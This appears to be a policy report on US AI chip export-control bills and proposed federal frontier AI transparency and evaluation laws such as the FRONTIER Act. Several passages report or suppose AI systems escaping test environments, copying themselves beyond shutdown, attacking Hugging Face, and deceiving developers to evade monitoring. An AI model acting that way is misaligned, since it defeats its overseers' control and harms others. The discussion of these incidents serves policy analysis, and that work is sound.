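The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). The White House opposed the bill (Roll Call, 2026). The committee's version banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win*, 2026). It also let Congress review other advanced chip sales through a process modelled on its review of arms sales.

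The defense bill shortens the ban to at least 18 months. If the period starts when the president signs the bill in December 2026, it could end around June 2028, while President Trump is still in office. The two-year version would have lasted until a month before he leaves. The ban is valuable because it would prevent the president from bargaining the chips away in a negotiation with Beijing while it is in force. It would not block any current trade, since Blackwell sales to China already face a presumption of denial.

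Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped one with a resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto it. Trump vetoed three such resolutions in 2019 over weapons for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. A review period would still let Congress learn of large chip sales before they happened, rather than only from the press, as it often does now.

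#### The MATCH Act

China can make some of the chips it can't buy, but it needs foreign machines to do so. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of the most sophisticated chipmaking machines it still buys, which the Dutch company ASML makes. The Commerce and State Departments would first ask allies to adopt matching controls. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Negotiators softened the part on maintenance, so ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

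### How a chip can prove where it is

The Chip Security Act is the only one of the three bills aimed mainly at smuggling. Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42–0 in March. It would require tracking mechanisms on advanced chips and make exporters notify the government if a chip leaves its intended location or someone tampers with it, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In Faisal's account of the defense bill, Commerce could accept inventory monitoring as an alternative.

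Location verification can work by timing a signal. A trusted server near the chip's declared location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

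Suppose the server is in Singapore, the owner says the chip is across the strait in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Even over a radio link, where signals travel at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply by fibre, and its owner could lengthen that delay but not shorten it.

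A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in Shanghai, or the network may have been busy or routed the signal indirectly. The method also works badly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, a different device in Malaysia can reply in its place. A Chinese customer may also be renting a chip that is where it should be, and the timing of its replies does not identify the user. Location verification would therefore not have stopped remote access, which may have supplied more computing power than smuggling did.

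It could still make inspections much more efficient. If chips had to respond once a week, an export control officer would start with a list of those that had stopped. In Megaspeed's case, investigators could have seen which of the 50,000 uncounted chips had stopped responding and when, instead of comparing import records with an inventory months later. Some of those chips would have turned out to be broken or in storage, but somebody would have had to explain why they had stopped responding.

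Nvidia is already moving in this direction. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, Faisal reports. A legal duty would also cover Nvidia's competitors and other kinds of customers, and Nvidia could not drop it after the hearings end.

### Remote access and whistleblowers

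The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly, whereas the November rule has to do so through controls on the hardware. The House passed the act in January 2026. The defense bill also contains remote-access language, as part of the AI Overwatch Act. Writing this power into law would make the November rule harder to challenge in court, which could matter because Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

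A bill from John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, addresses the gap inside the United States. It would require American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and determine whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). This could help produce the figure that the cloud providers refused to give ChinaTalk's analyst.

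Whistleblowers could reveal violations that signals and inspections miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would give people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. It copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion. An accountant who knows who really owns a front company, or a warehouse worker who sees labels being removed, could earn at least $10 million from a $100 million fine. But the reward depends on BIS pursuing the case, so the programme would not help if a superior at Commerce shelved the tip.

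### What more money would buy

The extra $215 million that BIS wants for fiscal year 2027 is less than a twentieth of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia hardware. Congress would provide the money through the annual spending bill for Commerce, so the defense bill would add duties for BIS without funding them.

The largest gain would probably come from inspections. An export control officer making two site visits a week could complete about 90 a year, so ten more officers in Southeast Asia could complete about 900. That would be enough to visit the region's large AI data centres repeatedly. Choosing some of the sites at random would also help measure how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The 290 additional enforcement agents in the request could follow up on what the visits found.

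BIS also needs licensing staff, especially now that the November rule requires an application for every sale to a locally owned data centre in five more countries. If BIS has too few people to read the applications, either honest buyers will wait for months or officials will approve orders without looking closely at who owns the buyer, which would let a company like Megaspeed get its chips with a licence.

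Better software would be comparatively cheap. Agents need a database to match serial numbers, customs records and company ownership across thousands of shipments, because no plausible number of them could do it by hand.

New agents take perhaps a year to recruit, clear and train, so money approved in early 2027 would have little effect on inspections before 2028. It would also be wasted if the CBS sources are right that cases stalled because superiors ignored them, since more investigators would not fix that. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring BIS to report every few months how many checks it made and how many chips it could not find, and to record who closed each major case and why.

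### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia stands to lose less from the new bills than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Faisal reports that the company cannot sell Blackwell chips to China now and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. They grew later in the year, but Nvidia has since stopped them. ASML has much more to lose, because it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

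The worry about encouraging Chinese chipmakers is more serious, and it grows as enforcement succeeds. If the government stopped several hundred thousand smuggled chips, the buyers would have a strong reason to order from Huawei instead. Supporters of the bills reply that Huawei could not fill those orders without foreign foundries and machines, which the foundry rule and the MATCH Act would restrict. That is a good answer for the next few years, as long as both measures hold. It gets weaker as Chinese firms learn to build the machines themselves, which the restrictions encourage them to do.

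Opponents of location verification mainly object that it would weaken security. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building hidden access or a kill switch into its chips would give hackers a target, and Chinese regulators had summoned the company to ask whether its H20 chip had such features. In September 2026, a trade group that includes Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. According to Roll Call, the group wrote that even the "impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology is harmful.

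A location check needs no kill switch. The chip only has to sign a message and return it, without accepting commands or revealing what it is computing. But the software that handles the message gives attackers another target, and inventory monitoring would better suit the military and financial customers that keep their computers off the internet. The concern about impressions is partly fair, since foreign buyers may distrust even a harmless feature, but Nvidia has weakened it by deciding to require many of the same customers to use tracking software.

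The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act on ASML's behalf. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the November rule. A Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence for chips that an American rival in Malaysia can import without one. Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November by saying, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes well beyond the rule.

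The United States needs these governments' help to enforce its export controls. Malaysian customs officers seized the suspicious servers at Kuala Lumpur, and BIS could inspect Megaspeed only with local help. Licensing honest buyers promptly and responding to Singapore's requests for assistance would each address much of the complaint, but BIS needs enough staff to do both.

### Whether existing law is enough

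Some critics of the bills think Congress is adding new laws to make up for officials who did not apply the old ones. A lot of evidence supports them. BIS (2026) told exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they still needed a licence to supply companies based in China, wherever the chips were going, because that requirement predated the AI diffusion rule. The foundry rule was in effect throughout. The administration restricted remote access in November under powers that Congress had granted in 2018, so it could have acted much earlier.

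The White House says it has "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", but the same administration set aside the diffusion rule and loosened the policy on the H200. It could also issue a regulation in 2027 that undoes what it did by regulation in November 2026. A statute would prevent that while in force, which is the best argument for the AI Overwatch Act, even though the act would change little at first.

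A statute can't make officials investigate. The diffusion rule remained legally binding after BIS stopped enforcing it, and a location-tracking law could also go unenforced. For the cases that allegedly stalled at Commerce, regular reports and access to BIS's files would help Congress more than another prohibition would.

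## Writing a transparency and evaluation law

California already makes frontier developers publish safety information, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the European Union regulates their models. Six large American companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Much of a federal law would therefore write into statute what companies already do voluntarily or because another government requires it. The drafting matters because a federal law could weaken the rules it replaces.

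The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists two more sponsors from each party. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is 74 pages long and has provisions on almost every question a drafter faces.

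### The rules companies already follow

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to the text of the law in Counsel Stack, a legal database. SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check any of this, so independent evaluation is the main thing a federal law could add.

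After amendments, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, shortly before the first draft of the federal bill came out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal statute would add less to New York's law than to California's. Its main advantage over both is that reports would reach officials who can act on them. No private company can match the federal government's classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, as OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out, and no state can either.

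The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice the EU published in July 2025, which several American companies have signed. The code requires a safety framework, a model report and, in most cases, outside evaluation. But developers send these documents to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. An American statute would give US officials their own copies and a right to ask questions.

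The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. A company that misses either date breaks no law. An earlier White House arrangement for reviewing models before release was even less open. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies would see its terms. A statute would make the terms public and attach penalties to them, and a later president could not drop them without Congress.

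### The federal proposals

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal would give the government the most power. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy and ban the release of any covered model whose developer did not take part.

A Senate disclosure bill from September 2026 would do much less. Its sponsors are Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published what Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as a comprehensive framework for dealing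 with "catastrophic" AI risks.

Anthropic has also written a bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

| Choice | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
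| What the public sees | Safety framework, model reports, redacted audits | Nothing required | Safety framework, model reports |
| Who evaluates | Private auditors, and licensed evaluators for the biggest companies | Department of Energy | Nobody required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | None | 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | No protection | Protection for safety staff |
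| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Other state laws | Displaced in three areas | Left alone | – |

### Who is covered

All three texts in the table count a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that. Reaching 10²⁶ would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours, or two months on 50,000 H100s. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which puts it far below the threshold.

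Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. It measures danger only roughly, though. Sen. Warner's office (2026) has published a bill that drops the computing threshold and covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. That definition would catch a small but dangerous model. But a developer might not know that the law applied until it had finished testing, and it would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

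A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, provided someone can change it. Suppose developers learn to get the same abilities from a third of the computing power each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years, so it would no longer legally count as a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act lets the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it, although the threshold is more likely to become too high than too low. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows a change in either direction, but the Energy Secretary's new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that figure itself. Letting the official under the FRONTIER Act lower the threshold too, subject to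 a vote in Congress, would be a sensible compromise.

The FRONTIER Act then sorts developers by money, counted over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

These tiers spare small companies the cost of audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, as saying the bill covers only a "handful of companies". But a developer has to meet both the spending test and the revenue test to enter a tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion training a powerful model and sold nothing would not count as large, so the bill would not require it to have a safety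 framework or an audit. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a laboratory can build, and the bill would lose little by dropping the revenue test.

It also needs a technical correction. Several clauses refer to lettered subsections of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. A court could probably work out what Congress meant, but a company could use the ambiguity to contest a fine.

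### What developers must publish

The FRONTIER Act limits most of its duties to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Many small frauds that add up to $1 billion would not count, because no single incident is big enough. SB 53 uses similar figures.

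Large developers would have to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they set risk thresholds, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and respond to incidents. If they changed the framework significantly, they would have 30 days to publish a justification. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a model report when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

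SB 53 requires much the same, but it lets each developer decide how demanding its framework should be. The FRONTIER Act's most useful addition here is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. New York's original RAISE text, in the version on the New York State Senate's website, instead required the document to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Congress could borrow that wording, since an auditor can't check a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

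Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This is a reasonable compromise, because a full account of how a model resists misuse would help people defeat its safeguards.

The ban on false statements is too narrow. It covers only statements in a model report that the company knows are false, so it would not apply to a false claim in a safety framework. SB 53, by contrast, forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them.

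A company needs no model report for a model it hasn't released, yet developers may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would have large developers send the government a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

### Who evaluates, and with what access

Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Each very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A company that followed a weak framework could pass the audit, but an IVO could find the framework itself inadequate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER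 Act Is Congress's Best* emphasises this difference. In *The Great American AI Act*, the June discussion draft from Rep. Trahan's office, licensed evaluators did both jobs.

An IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not suppress a bad result. The company would then have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. The public would get a redacted copy of the original report within 30 days. The company could impose security rules on the IVO, but the IVO would have to disclose any material limit on what it saw.

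The standard the IVO must apply is less satisfactory, because a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects its model to produce $100 billion in benefits, and the IVO thinks there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, although few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster from an aircraft or a power station. No one knows how to estimate the benefits or the risk reliably. Compliance with a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would be just as hard to measure, but a company could not meet that limit by predicting larger benefits.

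The company would also choose its own evaluator and presumably pay it, as companies do with financial auditors. The bill partly guards against this conflict of interest by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Losing the licence would be the main penalty, because the bill forbids IVOs to mislead but sets no fine for doing so, and it shields licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits.

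Government testing avoids this conflict. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Officials could test a model against classified information about weapons, which few private evaluators have. But the government's copy of the weights would give thieves another target, and the department could delay a release by working slowly.

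Another argument for starting with the government is that no private market for this kind of evaluation exists yet, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The group wants officials to do the work first and hand it over gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, adds that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that nobody has developed. A law that sets a date for an audit therefore can't ensure that the auditor will know what to measure.

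The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because the duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take a client. If the Under Secretary never licenses one, the duty never begins. As exporters saw with the foundry rule, an administration can easily leave a requirement in place without applying it. Congress could instead set a fixed date after which CAISI must do the evaluations if no IVO is available.

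It would help to give CAISI its own legal basis. The House Science Committee (2026) has drafted an amendment to another bill, H.R. 9363, that would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June discussion draft would also have written CAISI into law. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the draft would have put CAISI in charge of the evaluators. The July bill gives that job to the Under Secretary and doesn't mention CAISI.

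Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence. Outside evaluators could start sooner without waiting for official approval, but a developer could also shop around for a lenient evaluator. Temporary licences for organisations that already test models would keep most of that time saving without that risk.

### Which incidents, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act would require an incident report when any of four things happened:

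- someone stole, altered or gained unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a catastrophic risk caused actual harm
- the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk

SB 53 has almost the same list, but stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. That threshold is too high, because a copy of stolen weights can't be recalled and officials would want to know before anyone used it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the federal bill, singles out the triggers that require no harm as an improvement. It also notes that the sponsors cut the deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

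In 2026, models from OpenAI were behind what CFO Dive quotes as an "unprecedented cyber incident" at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If nobody was hurt, SB 53's loss-of-control trigger would not have applied. The federal bill would have given OpenAI three days to report the incident if it counted as a loss of control, but the bill never defines the term. It could mean that a model has left its test environment, or only that its developer can no longer shut it down. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, responded to the incident by proposing to add language on containment, meaning keeping a model inside a secure environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Congress should add a definition of loss of control at the same time.

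The 72-hour clock starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The bill lets developers amend their reports, which should ease critics' worry that short deadlines will lead to mistakes. Developers must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code varies the deadline with the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. That is gentler on developers, but they have to classify the event before they know which deadline applies, so a single deadline is simpler to follow in a crisis.

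### Whistleblowers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections, although the employees who worked on a safety report are the people most likely to know that it is false. The June discussion draft included such protections, as DLA Piper notes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This is correct, but any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a safety incident. The Under Secretary must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The bill also offers no protection or remedy to an employee fired for reporting.

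SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer on another team may discover the problem first, so a federal law could cover all employees and contractors. It could also forbid contracts that stop them from reporting, and pay them part of any fine, as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would for export violations. The reward would matter less here than in smuggling cases, because an AI researcher may own company stock worth far more than a tenth of a fine. Protection against losing that stock would probably do more to encourage reports.

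### Who enforces, and with what penalties

A company that broke the FRONTIER Act's publication, reporting or evaluation rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The smallest company that qualifies as very large earns about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take more than a fifth of its earnings. SB 53 also limits fines to $1 million per violation, but they don't increase each day, so a rich developer might find it cheaper to pay than to delay a release. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

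The US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developers' reports. This is one of the bill's best features because, if an administration lost interest in enforcing the law, California could still sue a developer over a missing audit.

The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is the new office at Commerce. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and build two confidential reporting systems, and would then license evaluators and review incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists these duties and points out how little the bill does to set up the office. The bill's one source of money is a registration fee for large developers, which may only cover the cost of registering them.

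The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could suspend a model in an emergency. After the allegations that Commerce's leaders shielded Nvidia from investigators, Congress has good reason to avoid giving one department this much discretion. Requiring the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary would help, as would regular reports on which incidents the office investigated.

The Senate disclosure bill would instead have the FTC enforce the rules. The FTC already pursues companies for false claims, which suits a law that only requires disclosure. But it has no testers like CAISI's, so it would struggle to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Private lawsuits are another option. Law360 reported that a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers on the same day Cantwell published her framework. Lawsuits don't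 depend on an agency's budget or willingness to act, but they usually begin after the harm has occurred.

#### Stopping a model

A bad evaluation would not by itself stop a release under the FRONTIER Act. The developer would have to describe its planned response, and the Under Secretary's rules might sometimes require it to fix the problem. The bill is mainly a disclosure law, with an added power to intervene in emergencies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023. Of the current proposals, only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would ban the release of untested models, comes close to licensing.

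If the Secretary made a preliminary finding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order could halt its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. An IVO that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

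Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. Anthropic's draft would instead make the government prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before it could block a model. Requiring court approval first protects companies from a Secretary who acts on a political grudge. But a model attacking computer networks could do great damage in the days a judge needs to hear the evidence. Letting the government act before a court reviews its decision seems right for a true emergency, though 45 days is a long time for a company to wait. A court hearing within a week would be fairer and would not delay the first response.

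A third bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security, CFO Dive reports. The FRONTIER Act would rule that out unless Congress expressly provided otherwise, because it makes the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would know which official they were dealing with, but if the Commerce Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the government could restrict a model on that ground.

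### Whether state law survives

Congress can set a minimum standard and let states demand more, set a single standard that displaces state law, or displace state law for only a few years. The FRONTIER Act sets a single standard in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the act targets.

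*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, argues for a single standard on the grounds that developers would otherwise have to follow a patchwork of rules. Companies can already satisfy both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act with much the same documents, so the burden is modest now. It would grow if ten states each required a different audit.

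States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Ordinary negligence and consumer law would also still apply. The broader June draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors narrowed the clause after seven weeks of feedback, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. But they also dropped the time limit.

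The remaining wording has three problems. First, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it is unclear whether a duty that SB 53 has imposed since January 2026 counts as new. The sponsors evidently think it does, but California could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

The preemption clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. Neither a state nor, under the July text, the Under Secretary could require a safety report from the developer of a smaller model, even if that model turned out to be dangerous. A one-line change limiting preemption to the developers that the federal law regulates would fix this.

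The most serious problem is that preemption has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, while most of the federal duties would begin a year or more later. Some groups that welcomed the revised bill want state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to reactions on Capitol Releases. Waiting would add almost no burden for developers, since they already comply with SB 53, and they would still end up with a single national standard.

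Whistleblower protection would probably survive, because retaliation against employees isn't one of the three areas. A developer could still challenge SB 53's requirement for an internal reporting channel, so Congress should say explicitly that whistleblower laws remain in force.

### One company under two laws

Suppose Congress passes the July text unchanged and the president signs it on 1 July 2027. A Californian company has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It has already trained one frontier model, so it counts as a very large frontier developer under the federal law and a large frontier developer under SB 53.

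In 2028 it trains another model with 300 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 50 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just under the threshold. The company then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which improves the model by rewarding it for good answers. Both laws count this later training, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which makes it a frontier model.

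The company releases the model on 1 October 2028. On 10 January 2029 it discovers that the model has broken out of a test environment and made a copy of itself that staff cannot shut down, though nobody is hurt.

| Date | FRONTIER Act | SB 53, if Congress had not acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Model reports required from now on; similar state duties end | Safety framework already published |
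| 28 December 2027 | Commerce's rules and reporting system due | No change |
| 1 July 2028 | Company publishes its safety framework, registers and hires an auditor | No change |
| 1 October 2028 | Model report | Model report |
| 13 January 2029 | Incident report due | Probably none due |
| 1 July 2029 | IVO in place, if Commerce licensed the first one a year earlier | None required |

From July 2027 to July 2028, no American law would require the company to have a safety framework. It might keep its old one anyway, and European rules would still apply, but a California prosecutor could no longer enforce the framework. For the first six months, there might also be no federal system for reporting incidents.

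After that, the federal law requires more. The company would have three days after the discovery to report the incident to Commerce. Under SB 53, it would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived it in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, and it would have until 25 January to do so. If the company reported ten days late, the federal fine could reach $10 million, compared with $1 million in California.

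The outside judgement on whether the company's safeguards are adequate would come last. An IVO that started work on 1 July 2029 would have until about the end of the year, 15 months after the model went on sale, to deliver its first report. By then the company would probably have replaced the model.

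## Judging whether transparency and evaluation duties work

A disclosure law makes AI safer only if a company publishes information that is true and specific enough to check, someone with the power to act reads it, and the company then behaves differently. Lawmakers could easily mistake publication for success, because documents are easy to count.

Transparency and evaluation duties have a short record. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, whose agents caused the year's best-known incident, the July attack on Hugging Face. Other developers may have complied better or worse than OpenAI.

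### What developers publish

Two scorecards from December 2025 show roughly where developers stood just before SB 53 took effect. One is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities give companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The 13 companies averaged 40, compared with 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the drop in the average probably overstates how much disclosure declined.

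Many of those points have little to do with severe risk. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's score sheet, one point is for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. The other scorecard, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, is closer to the purpose of SB 53. Outside experts graded eight developers on their safety practices, and the highest grade was a C+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the same graders ask the same questions again, any change in scores will be some evidence of the new laws' effect.

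In May 2026, more than four months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the framework it wrote for that law and the EU's AI Act. Its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework was already public.

Incident reports are much harder to count, because California keeps them confidential. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. The first summary will be the first public count, and Congress should be able to read it before voting on a bill. It may omit the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside the state's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico. OpenAI revealed the attack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

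### Whether the documents are specific and true

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice compared OpenAI's conduct with its published promises. In February the group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026).

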